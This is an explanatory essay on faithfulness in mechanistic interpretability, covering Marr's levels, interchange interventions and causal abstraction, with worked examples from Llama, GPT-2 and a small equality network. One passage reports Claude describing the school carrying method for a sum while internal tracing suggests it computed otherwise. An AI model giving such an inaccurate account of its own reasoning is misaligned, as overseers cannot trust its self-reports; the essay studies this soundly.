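# How the faithfulness of an explanation depends on the level at which a neural network is described

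## What it means to explain a network faithfully

An explanation of a neural network is faithful if it matches how the network produces its outputs. Researchers can describe the same network in several ways, from the individual numbers inside it up to a short procedure in words, and an explanation that fits one description may not fit another. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for faithful explanations by examining the internals of trained networks, most often language models, and trying to work out the procedure that turns an input into an output.

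Explaining a neural network is difficult even though researchers can read every number in it, change any of them and repeat an experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare these researchers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Such a physicist might still not understand the larger systems that the atoms make up.

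### Weights, features, circuits and algorithms

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input. For example, suppose a neuron, which is one unit of a layer, multiplies two inputs by the weights 1 and −1, adds the products and replaces any negative result with zero. Its activation is 2 on the inputs 5 and 3, and 0 on the inputs 3 and 5.

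Language models apply this scheme to text. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, has about eight billion weights. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a list of activations for each token at every layer, and uses the last layer's activations at the final token to predict the next token. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how this model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Their findings illustrate four kinds of description.

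A description by weights gives their numerical values. For the months question, it would include the entries of three large matrices in layer 18 and the formula that combines them. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations, often as a direction in activation space. In layer 18, the activations encode the sum 14 as positions on several circles, one each for its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behavior. Here it includes 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer, which fall into separate groups for the different circles. An algorithm is a sequence of steps that someone could follow without knowing anything about neurons. Here the steps are to convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

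Each of these is a level of description, meaning a choice of units for describing the network. The list is similar but not identical to the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any system that processes information.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The current use of "faithful" owes much to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Plausibility, in the paper's terms, is how convincing an explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

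In their example of the danger, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached that prediction. They also argued that human judgment cannot test faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and a critic who looks hard enough will always find some input on which it fails.

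An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as an example from addition shows. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. For the sum 36 + 59, they found one path that roughly estimates the total and a parallel path that works out the last digit exactly. The two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. That reply is plausible but, if the tracing is right, unfaithful. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), suggests this may be because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The summary also says that the tracing method captures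 only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artifacts. The judgment that Claude's reply is unfaithful therefore depends on a second explanation, the one produced by tracing, which has been only partly checked.

### Same outputs, different process

To add 36 and 59 by the school method, you start with 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. Under the parallel method, suppose the rough path narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, and the exact path gives a last digit of 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer is 95, found without carrying. The two methods agree on every sum if the ten numbers always include the true total.

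Both kinds of process seem to occur in real networks. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports that small networks of the type used in language models learned the school method. The researchers could assign each step (adding the digits, checking whether a sum reaches ten, finding where the carried 1 belongs, adding it) to a particular part of the network. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes another arrangement in larger language models, where separate groups of neurons produce the hundreds, tens and units of 347 + 231 in parallel.

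A test that looks only at answers cannot tell such networks apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has *behavioral* faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory* faithfulness if its steps match the model's internal steps. Here, "faithfulness" on its own means the second, because that is the property at issue when researchers ask how a network works. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption they reported without endorsing. The addition methods are a counterexample to the "only if" half, since they give the same answers through different steps.

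### Interventions

Researchers who want evidence about process have to look inside the network, but finding information in its activations is not enough, because later steps may not use it. At the word "August", for example, Llama's activations arrange the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Feucht and colleagues found evidence that the model does not answer the question by moving six places round this circle. At the final token, where the model assembles its answer, they could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, although their other tests showed the answer taking shape in layer 18.

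An intervention sets part of a network to a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation run and records what changes downstream. When Claude answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activates features for Texas on the way to "Austin". Anthropic's researchers replaced those features with the ones for California, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". The swap is evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, which a correlation between the Texas features and the answer would not have shown.

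Setting an activation to a value that the network never reaches by itself may reveal little about how the network normally works. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using the value that the activation would have had on a different input. Because that input is known, researchers can also use the proposed algorithm to work out what the value should mean and predict a specific new output. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) take this second advantage from earlier work.

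Their example is the sum of three numbers, X + Y + Z. One method adds X and Y first and then Z, another adds Y and Z first and then X, and a third gets the total in a single step. One interchange intervention calculates 2 + 3 + 4 but replaces the intermediate result, P, with its value from 7 + 1 + 5.

| Method | P in 2 + 3 + 4 | P in 7 + 1 + 5 | Output of 2 + 3 + 4 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
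| X + Y first | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Y + Z first | 7 | 6 | 9 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| All at once | 9 | 13 | 9 | 13 |

All three methods give 9 without the swap, but each gives a different number with it. To find out which method a network uses, a researcher looks for a part that behaves like P, swaps that part's value between many pairs of inputs, and counts how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

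Pîslar and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, after further training had made it perfect at adding three numbers between 1 and 10. The model kept X, Y and Z separate up to layer 4, and only the total remained by layer 11. Between those layers, "X + Y first" was more accurate than the other two pairings but still only partly accurate, which suggests that the network does not move from one stage to the next in clean steps. The description in which all three numbers are added at once scored perfectly at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it is always accurate but leaves the network as much a black box as before, so a perfect score means little unless one also knows how much the explanation claimed.

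Interchange interventions could test whether Llama uses the clock or ordinary addition. If the model moved round a circle of twelve months, sums of 3 and 15 would lead to the same internal state, since both end in March. Feucht and colleagues inserted activations from the months questions into plain addition problems. Activations from "six months after August" tended to make the model output 14, or sometimes 114, and questions with the same month as their answer but different sums led to different numbers. The model produced the predicted sum, with or without the extra hundred, in over 60 percent of cases and never produced a month. Even when Llama got the month wrong, as it did for "twenty months after October", the swap recovered the correct sum 63 percent of the time. A follow-up experiment, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), found that the model answered every months question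 correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3 percent of questions over all sums up to 96. This is what we would expect if the model adds well but struggles to convert large totals into months.

A little under 40 percent of those swaps did not give the predicted number. In a further test, the researchers moved the activations along the circles to a sum of their choosing. This worked, but with a scaling factor of ten, far outside the normal range. Goodfire, the company where part of the research took place, therefore describes the story as compelling but incomplete in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

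### In which units?

Each of these experiments required deciding what counts as a part of the process. Pîslar and colleagues looked for P in a 256-dimensional subspace, which combines many activations, rather than in single neurons. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness, an explanation must match the model's activations layer by layer, which makes the layer the unit. Jacovi and Goldberg had already asked what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes, and had found no standard answer.

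The claim that an explanation matches a network's process is incomplete until we specify the units in which to describe that process. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives two extremes, both exact: a single variable that turns the input into the output, and something like a billion variables, one per neuron, linked by elementary operations.

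An explanation can be faithful at one level of description, uninformative at another and, if read carelessly, false at a third. As a claim about the algorithm, the earlier explanation that Llama adds 6 and 8 and converts 14 into February has fairly good support from the interventions. As a claim about features it is incomplete, because it would also fit a model that stored numbers along a line or in binary. It does not identify a circuit. Anyone who took it to mean that a single neuron holds the number 14 would be mistaken, since separate groups of neurons compute separate remainders.

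The first of three broad responses is that one level is privileged, so an explanation is faithful only if it matches the network at that level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a unique "ur-explanation", an idealized account of its behavior in terms of its learned internal structures, and they place the match between explanation and network at the level of the algorithm. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, favor the level of the weights. They reason that the weights do the computing, so an explanation should break the weights themselves into parts, and that parts that pass strict enough tests are strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. A footnote adds that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. These two versions of the response are both defensible but favor different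 levels, so defenders of either need a reason for choosing their level that does not already assume it is privileged.

Alternatively, faithfulness may be relative to a level. Sun and Toneva's framework suggests this, since choosing different variables may produce a different, equally legitimate interpretation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reach a related position from the philosophy of computation, that a system carries out an algorithm only relative to a set of permitted translations between its states and the algorithm's variables. Someone who takes this view can accept several explanations of one network as faithful, provided each specifies its level and translation, but still has to explain what happens if two of them appear to disagree.

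The last possibility is that the notion of faithfulness is empty. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if almost any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, then almost any physical system carries out almost any computation, and claiming that it does tells us almost nothing. Similarly, a sufficiently flexible translation between a network and an algorithm might make an arbitrary algorithm fit, and interchange interventions would then give high scores to explanations that have nothing to do with how the network works. As one precaution, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the translation as part of the explanation under test. Whether faithfulness can be relative without being empty depends on whether there are good grounds for allowing some translations and ruling out others. With the formal test of an algorithm against a network, we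 can state what those grounds would have to be.

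## Marr's three levels and the scale of the parts

Weights and circuits fit on a scale from small to large, because a circuit contains many weights. Although an algorithm can look like a further step on the scale that runs through weights, features and circuits, it doesn't belong there, because it is not a part of the network. To make this distinction, many researchers have borrowed a scheme from Marr's *Vision* (1982), a book about how brains and machines see.

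### The cash register

Marr argued that understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what a machine does and why. To explain why a cash register adds rather than multiplies, Marr listed what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the items makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr claimed that these rules define addition, but adding hours on a clock also obeys all four. To rule that out, a shopkeeper would at least have to require that every extra item raises the bill. The example still shows what Marr meant by a computational theory, which is an account of a task that leaves out how anyone carries it out.

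The algorithmic level describes how the machine adds numbers, including how it represents them and what procedure it applies to that representation. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. With Arabic numerals, a cash register can add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. A representation usually allows several procedures, so the register could also add the same numerals another way.

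The implementation level concerns the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as a cash register full of transistors, but with very different equipment.

### How loosely the levels constrain each other

Marr described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely", with a wide choice available at each. In 1976, for example, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for stereo vision, which means seeing depth by comparing the images from two eyes. Experiments on human perception then persuaded them that the brain does not use it, so in 1979 they proposed another for the same computational theory. An explanation can therefore be right at one level and wrong at another.

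The levels are not fully independent. Marr's earlier paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* describes four "nearly independent" levels, with an extra one between algorithm and hardware at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. In an imagined conversation near the end of *Vision*, a skeptic asks whether the levels are really independent, and Marr answers "Not really". The computational theory depends only on the task, but the algorithm depends on both the task and the hardware. Brains have about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, which suits parallel algorithms, whereas the computers of Marr's day suited serial ones.

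Marr also accepted the skeptic's suggestion that a brain might compute only a "poor man's version" of the best theory. He thought this was probably true of how people judge an object's shape from its shading. Exact equations exist for the problem, but people are not very good at it and may rely on simple assumptions that often fail.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses these connections to guide research. If a mathematical analysis shows that no network with a certain architecture can solve a problem, it rules out the claim that such a network solves it, however many test examples the network gets right. In the other direction, a good account of the task can help researchers decide which steps to look for among the parts.

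### Parts inside wholes

*Vision* also uses the word "level" in a second sense, for the scale at which a system is described. A physicist describes a bottle of gas by the temperature and pressure of the whole gas, not by a separate equation for each of its particles. A neural network can similarly be described at the scale of a weight, a neuron, a layer or the whole network. Vilas and colleagues call the two senses "orthogonal", which means that choosing a level in one sense does not settle the level in the other.

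We can check this by hand on a network with two inputs, x and y, and one neuron. The neuron subtracts y from x and replaces any negative result with zero. The network outputs the neuron's activation plus y. If the inputs are 5 and 3, the neuron gives 2 and the output is 5. If they are 3 and 5, the neuron gives 0 and the output is also 5. The network outputs the larger of its two inputs. We can ask Marr's questions, except "why", about either the neuron or the whole network.

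| Part | What it computes | How | With what |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron | How far x exceeds y, or zero if it does not | Subtract y from x, then replace a negative result with zero | Connections with weights 1 and −1, and the zero rule |
| The whole network | The larger of x and y | Find how far x exceeds y, then add y | The neuron, and connections with weight 1 from the neuron and from y to the output |

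The neuron's entry under "What it computes" is also a step in the network's entry under "How", so what a part computes is a piece of how the whole works.

Features do not fit neatly on the scale of sizes. A feature that is a direction in activation space may involve every neuron in a layer, and each of those neurons may take part in many other features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) accordingly describes the field's methods as differing in both scale and form. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) challenges the search for one right scale, arguing that biologists and neuroscientists explain things by mechanisms at several levels of organization, none of which has a unique claim to be the mechanistic one. If so, being the smallest parts does not by itself make weights the privileged level for explanations.

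### A circuit is not yet an algorithm

Suppose a researcher knows the parts of the small network but not what they do. She sets the neuron to zero and runs the network on 5 and 3. The output falls from 5 to 3, so she learns that the neuron belongs to the circuit that finds the larger number, but not which algorithm the circuit uses.

For example, a different network might have a neuron that is 1 if x is larger and 0 otherwise. Later parts of that network would compute x − y and add it to y whenever the neuron is 1. Setting this neuron to zero would also change the output on 5 and 3 from 5 to 3. An interchange intervention would distinguish the two networks. If the researcher runs each network on 5 and 3 but gives the neuron the value it has on 7 and 3, the original network outputs 3 + 4 = 7. The other network outputs 5, because its neuron is 1 for both pairs.

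A circuit is larger than a weight, but finding one still answers a question about which parts matter. Vilas and colleagues think that many interpretability studies stop there, treating the location of an important part as an explanation of the mechanism. They cite research on language models which found that knowing which layers carry a fact does not ensure that editing those layers will successfully change the fact. They suggest one possible reason is that researchers had misjudged what the layers do. Similarly, a list of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama would show where the model answers questions about months, but not that it does so by adding.

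### Where researchers place their methods

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, keep Marr's three levels. The computational level covers studies of what a network can do, including careful experiments on its behavior. The algorithmic level covers how the network encodes and transforms information. The implementation level covers weights, neurons, layers, attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) and the circuits they form, so it includes parts of very different sizes. He, Achterberg and colleagues think interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level.

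Vilas and colleagues use four levels, adding one for "primitives", the basic operations and representations that make up a network's algorithms. The added level brings back the one Marr dropped, with a somewhat different meaning. Their example is a language model that recalls facts.

- At the computational level, the model receives a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", and returns the missing item, "Paris".
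- At the algorithmic level, it might raise the scores of items associated with the subject, the relation and the two together, add the scores and choose the highest. Suppose that "France" gives 2 points each to Paris and Lyon, "capital" gives 1 point each to Paris and Rome, and the pair adds nothing. Paris then wins with 3.
- The primitive might be a key-value memory, in which one list of numbers detects a pattern in the input and a paired list supplies the associated information.
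- At the implementation level, researchers would look for this memory in particular layers.

The two frameworks agree on the general scheme but put some of the same methods at different levels, including sparse autoencoders, probes and induction heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information from activations. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

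| Method or finding | He and colleagues | Vilas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Finding features | Algorithmic, for sparse autoencoders | Implementation |
| Probes | Algorithmic, and also implementation | Implementation, for probes that locate neurons |
| Induction heads | Implementation | Primitives |
| Swapping activations to test an algorithm | Algorithmic, and also implementation | A link between the two |

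These differences are understandable, because a single method can support several kinds of claim. A sparse autoencoder gives a researcher directions in activation space, which can be treated as parts of the network. The researcher can also say what each direction represents, and Marr places the choice of representation at the algorithmic level. It therefore seems better to assign levels to claims than to methods. He et al. come close to this when they recommend that each study state the level of its main claim. They give three examples about grammar. The claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the verb is algorithmic. The claim that certain neurons encode the subject's number is about implementation.

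*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps Marr's three levels and pairs each with tools from another field: computational modeling for a model's function, cognitive psychology for the solutions it finds, and neuroscience for its weights and units. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) treats prompting, or studying a model through its ordinary inputs and outputs, as behavioral science, and describes mechanistic interpretability as a look into the "neural substrate". In Marr's terms, this puts all of interpretability at the implementation level, whereas He and colleagues place part of it at the algorithmic level.

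Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply Marr's levels to language models. Engineers understand the hardware that a language model runs on, the software that turns input into output, and the training objective. These seem to answer all three of Marr's questions, but nobody can predict from them everything a model will be able to do, because they describe the program that trains and runs the network and not the procedure that the network learned, which depends on its weights. We have to ask the three questions again about that procedure, so a claim about levels should also specify which system it concerns.

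The philosopher Kathleen Creel proposed another threefold division in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realizes that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Despite its name, functional transparency is closest to Marr's algorithmic level, and neither of the other two covers his question of why the system should compute one function rather than another. Run transparency does cover something that Marr's levels leave in the background. A cash register with a sound algorithm may still give a wrong total because of a faulty wire, and an explanation of how it normally works would be unfaithful to that run.

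### Unfaithful explanations of parts and steps

At the implementation level, an explanation is unfaithful if it misdescribes what the parts do. For example, it would be wrong to say that the neuron in the small network stores x, because its activation is 2 when the inputs are 5 and 3. Such errors can be hard to detect in large networks because, as He and colleagues point out, a network may repair itself when one part is changed. If the output stays the same after a researcher disables a part, other parts may have taken over its work.

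An algorithmic explanation is unfaithful if the network reaches its outputs by other steps. For example, someone might say that a network adds numbers by the method taught in school when it actually adds them in parallel. A system's mistakes can provide evidence about its steps because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Such evidence led him and Poggio to reject their first account of stereo vision.

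A network that added by the school method but sometimes failed to carry could give 85 for 36 + 59, but it would still get 32 + 45 = 77 right because that sum needs no carrying. With the parallel method, if the rough path ran a little high on 32 + 45 and gave a range of 78 to 87, the answer would be 87, the only number in that range ending in 7. The pattern of mistakes is therefore a clue to the algorithm, although another fault could produce the same pattern.

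A match in behavior is much less informative when there are no revealing mistakes. Researchers disagree about this when debating whether language models can teach us how people process language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to commentators, including Resnik, and Nair and Phillips, who warn that a match with human behavior at the computational level does not by itself justify conclusions about the other two levels. The reply still defends the expectation that models and people will converge on similar mechanisms, but it agrees that researchers must specify which level they are explaining and what evidence bears on it.

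### Can "it computes the sum" be unfaithful?

Suppose someone says only that a network computes the sum of two numbers, meaning that it gives the right total for every pair of inputs. This could be true of a network that uses the school method, the parallel method or a memorized table. Only a wrong total could make the statement false. It cannot be unfaithful to the network's internal steps, because it doesn't describe them.

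False claims about behavior can still be hard to spot. Vilas and colleagues distinguish observed behavior from the capacity researchers infer from it. A network that separates photographs of cats and dogs from photographs of objects may seem to have learned a general concept of an animal when it has only learned which backgrounds go with which label. Likewise, a network that memorized the hundred sums of two numbers from 1 to 10 would pass every test in that range but might fail on 11 + 2. Looking inside the network could lead a researcher to expect this failure, but the claim that the network can add would still be false because of its output on an untested input.

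Some computational-level claims are about what a network approximates. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a system of symbols and rules may correctly describe the problem people solve, while mechanisms more like neural networks solve it very well but not perfectly. Knowing which system a network approximates can help explain its behavior. This idea is close to Marr's poor man's version. A claim about approximation is harder to refute with a single wrong answer, so someone who defends it has to say how good the approximation is and over which inputs. Otherwise, no error would count against it.

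An explanation can also be wrong about Marr's "why." The claim that a network adds because its training rewarded correct totals could be wrong even if every total is right, for example if the training rewarded something else that required addition. That mistake would be about the network's history, not about the process that produces its answers.

Unlike the claim about the adding network, the claim that Llama computes 6 + 8 on the way from "six months after August" to "February" can be unfaithful, because the sum is an intermediate result. The claim says what a part of the process computes and, as in the table for the small network, this is a claim about how the whole works. Llama outputs a month, so Feucht and colleagues had to intervene on its activations to find evidence for the sum.

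The same point explains why Pîslar and colleagues' trivial model, which added three numbers in a single step, got a perfect score. The model's description included no intermediate sum that an interchange intervention could show to be wrong. Faithfulness begins to matter once an explanation includes at least one step between input and output, which helps explain why Ayonrinde and Jaburi place it at the level of the algorithm.

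## Testing whether an algorithm describes a network

An explanation with an intermediate step predicts what happens inside the network. To test that prediction, we need a rule for deciding when a step in the explanation matches a part of the network. Causality researchers developed such a rule for systems in general, including gases, climates and elections, and others later applied it to neural networks. The rule compares a detailed and a coarse causal model of the same system. A causal model is a set of variables, together with functions that determine the value of each variable from the values of others.

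### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the rule with a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The task involves two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs (AABB) or in neither (ABCD), and no if they match in only one (ABCC). In the researchers' small version, each of the four objects is a 0 or a 1.

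An obvious algorithm compares the four inputs, A1 to A4, in two pairs. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 is defined the same way for A3 and A4. The answer C is 1 (yes) if B1 equals B2 and 0 (no) otherwise. These seven variables and their rules make up a causal model.

The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. Its weights are not variables in this model. They belong to the rules, which fix each unit's activation from the layer before. If the inputs are x1 to x4, the rules are:

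- First hidden layer: h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3).
- Second hidden layer: k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = h1 + h2, k4 = h3 + h4.
- Output: y = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99 × k3 − 0.99 × k4).

The network answers yes if y is 0 and no if y is greater than 0. The sum h1 + h2 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair.

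If the signs before 0.99 were plus instead of minus, the input 1, 0, 1, 0 would give y = 1.98 and the answer no, although both pairs differ and the right answer is yes. With minus signs, y is 0. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for a larger version of the network with the same minus signs. The 0.99 terms become necessary when objects can have more than two values. On 0, 1, 0, 3, both pairs differ, but by different amounts, so k1 + k2 is 2, and without the 0.99 terms the network would wrongly answer no.

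### Two routes to the same state

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced the exact transformation, a relation between two causal models that agree about the effects of interventions. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard, the condition is:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

- L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model, here the algorithm.
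- i is an intervention on the network, and L_i is the network with that intervention in place.
- Run gives the value of every variable when the computation is finished.
- τ (tau) translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm.
- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into a state of the algorithm, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. Both methods must give the same state for every intervention that ω covers.

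For the equality network, τ maps h1 and h2 to B1, and h3 and h4 to B2. B1 and B2 are each 1 if their two units have equal values and 0 otherwise. τ keeps the input values, maps y = 0 to C = 1, and ignores the second hidden layer.

On the base input 0, 0, 1, 1, all the hidden units are 0, so y is 0 and the answer is yes. On the donor input 1, 0, 0, 0, the network has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. If we run the base input again but give h1 and h2 their donor values, k1 and k3 become 1, y rises to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer flips to no. In the algorithm's variables, this state is B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0.

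By the other route, the intervention becomes "set B1 to 0". In the algorithm, B2 is still 1 because the last two inputs match. B1 and B2 are unequal, so C is 0, which agrees with the first route.

The donor's own answer was no, so the swap might simply have carried that answer across. A second test rules this out by keeping the same donor and changing the base input to 0, 0, 1, 0, so that the network's answer to each input is no before the swap. After the swap, h1 and h3 are both 1, so k1 and k2 are 0, y is 0, and the network's answer is yes. The algorithm predicts this because B1 and B2 are now both 0, which means it treats both pairs as different.

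The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and donor for the first comparison alone. We need to check only four cases, because the second hidden layer uses only the sums h1 + h2 and h3 + h4, and each sum is 0 or 1 for every input.

| h1 + h2 | h3 + h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | y | Network's answer | B1, B2 | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |
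| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |

The algorithm therefore predicts every swap correctly, whether we replace the first pair of hidden values, the second pair or both.

Rubenstein and colleagues put two conditions on ω. Every intervention that the coarse model allows must be the translation of at least one intervention on the detailed model, so that every coarse intervention can be carried out. If one intervention on the detailed model extends another by setting more variables, its translation must extend the other's translation.

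Their example of a failure is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease, in studies that gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can raise the total by the same amount, so no rule that uses only the total can correctly predict the effects of both diets on heart disease.

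### Which translations to allow

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that exact transformations are too easy to find, partly because models that behave differently can give the same probabilities. Suppose Y either copies X or reverses it, depending on the toss of a fair coin. Whatever value we give X, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A model in which Y is just a coin toss, unconnected to X, gives the same probabilities under every intervention on X, so it counts as an exact transformation. In the original model, however, changing X while leaving the coin alone always changes Y. Beckers and Halpern's first fix was to require a match for every probability distribution, which the coin-toss model fails if the coin is biased.

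A trained network is usually deterministic once its input is fixed, so this problem mostly disappears. Their other reason still applies. Choosing ω separately from τ can hide important differences between the interventions on the two models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains an example in which the coarse model still passes after losing the causal link between two of its variables.

Beckers and Halpern proposed a series of stricter definitions, ending with constructive abstraction, which they expected to be the most useful in practice. To construct such an abstraction, a researcher divides the detailed variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each coarse variable and a leftover group for whatever the coarse model ignores. A map then computes each coarse variable's value from the values in its group. These maps determine τ and ω, so the researcher cannot adjust ω separately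 to get a match. The translation we used for the equality network has this form, with the second hidden layer as the leftover group.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues break any such translation into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. For the equality network, we drop the second hidden layer, merge h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, then merge the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the value "different".

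Merging values can improve an explanation. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

But merging values can also produce an algorithm that doesn't describe the network. The previous section's small network outputs the larger of x and y. If we merge all the positive values of its neuron into "x is larger", the resulting algorithm fails the swap described there. When we run both on x = 5 and y = 3, but with the neuron's value taken from a run on x = 7 and y = 3, the algorithm outputs 5 and the network outputs 7. *Causal Abstraction* presents a merger of this kind as successful in a slightly larger network that also finds a maximum, but under the same swap that network outputs 6 and the merged algorithm outputs 5.

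The maps also need not cover every value that a researcher could force into a network. Suppose we set h1 and h2 both to 1 in the equality network when the second pair matches. Equal values translate to B1 = 1, so the algorithm outputs yes. But the network adds h1 and h2 to get 2, so y becomes 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network outputs no. No input produces this state, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. Geiger, Harding and Icard count only hidden values that real inputs produce, so this mismatch does not refute the algorithm. A constructive abstraction therefore describes the network in its normal range, and may not predict what happens when a researcher sets hidden values outside it.

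### Three descriptions of the equality network

The two-comparison algorithm is not the only one that gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs.

A one-step description has a single internal variable, which holds the final answer. We can match this variable to the whole second hidden layer. If we replace all four k values with the donor's, the output becomes the donor's answer, as the description predicts. Like the trivial model for adding three numbers, this description passes every test. It would pass on any network that does the task correctly, because everything after a layer depends only on that layer. The description is true of the equality network, but it leaves out that the network makes comparisons, including a comparison of the first pair.

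An explanation that covers only inputs and outputs goes further in the same direction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues put LIME in this category. LIME fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs near a particular input. However detailed the simple model is, LIME checks it only against those outputs, which amounts to testing a causal model with two variables.

Another description compares the first pair and stores the result as B1 in h1 and h2, but works out the answer directly from the four inputs without using B1. If we put the donor values for h1 and h2 into the run on 0, 0, 1, 1, this description predicts that the answer will still be yes, but the network's answer changes to no, so the description fails. Checking only the network's answers, or whether h1 and h2 contain the result of the comparison, would not have revealed the error.

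### Partial matches

An exact transformation either holds or does not, and it seldom holds for networks trained on complex tasks. Most scientific models are also inexact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, point out that the ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful for controlling them. Their main example is a coarse model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific, that approximately predicts the effects of changes. Eberhardt had earlier helped to build the model from detailed measurements of winds and sea temperatures.

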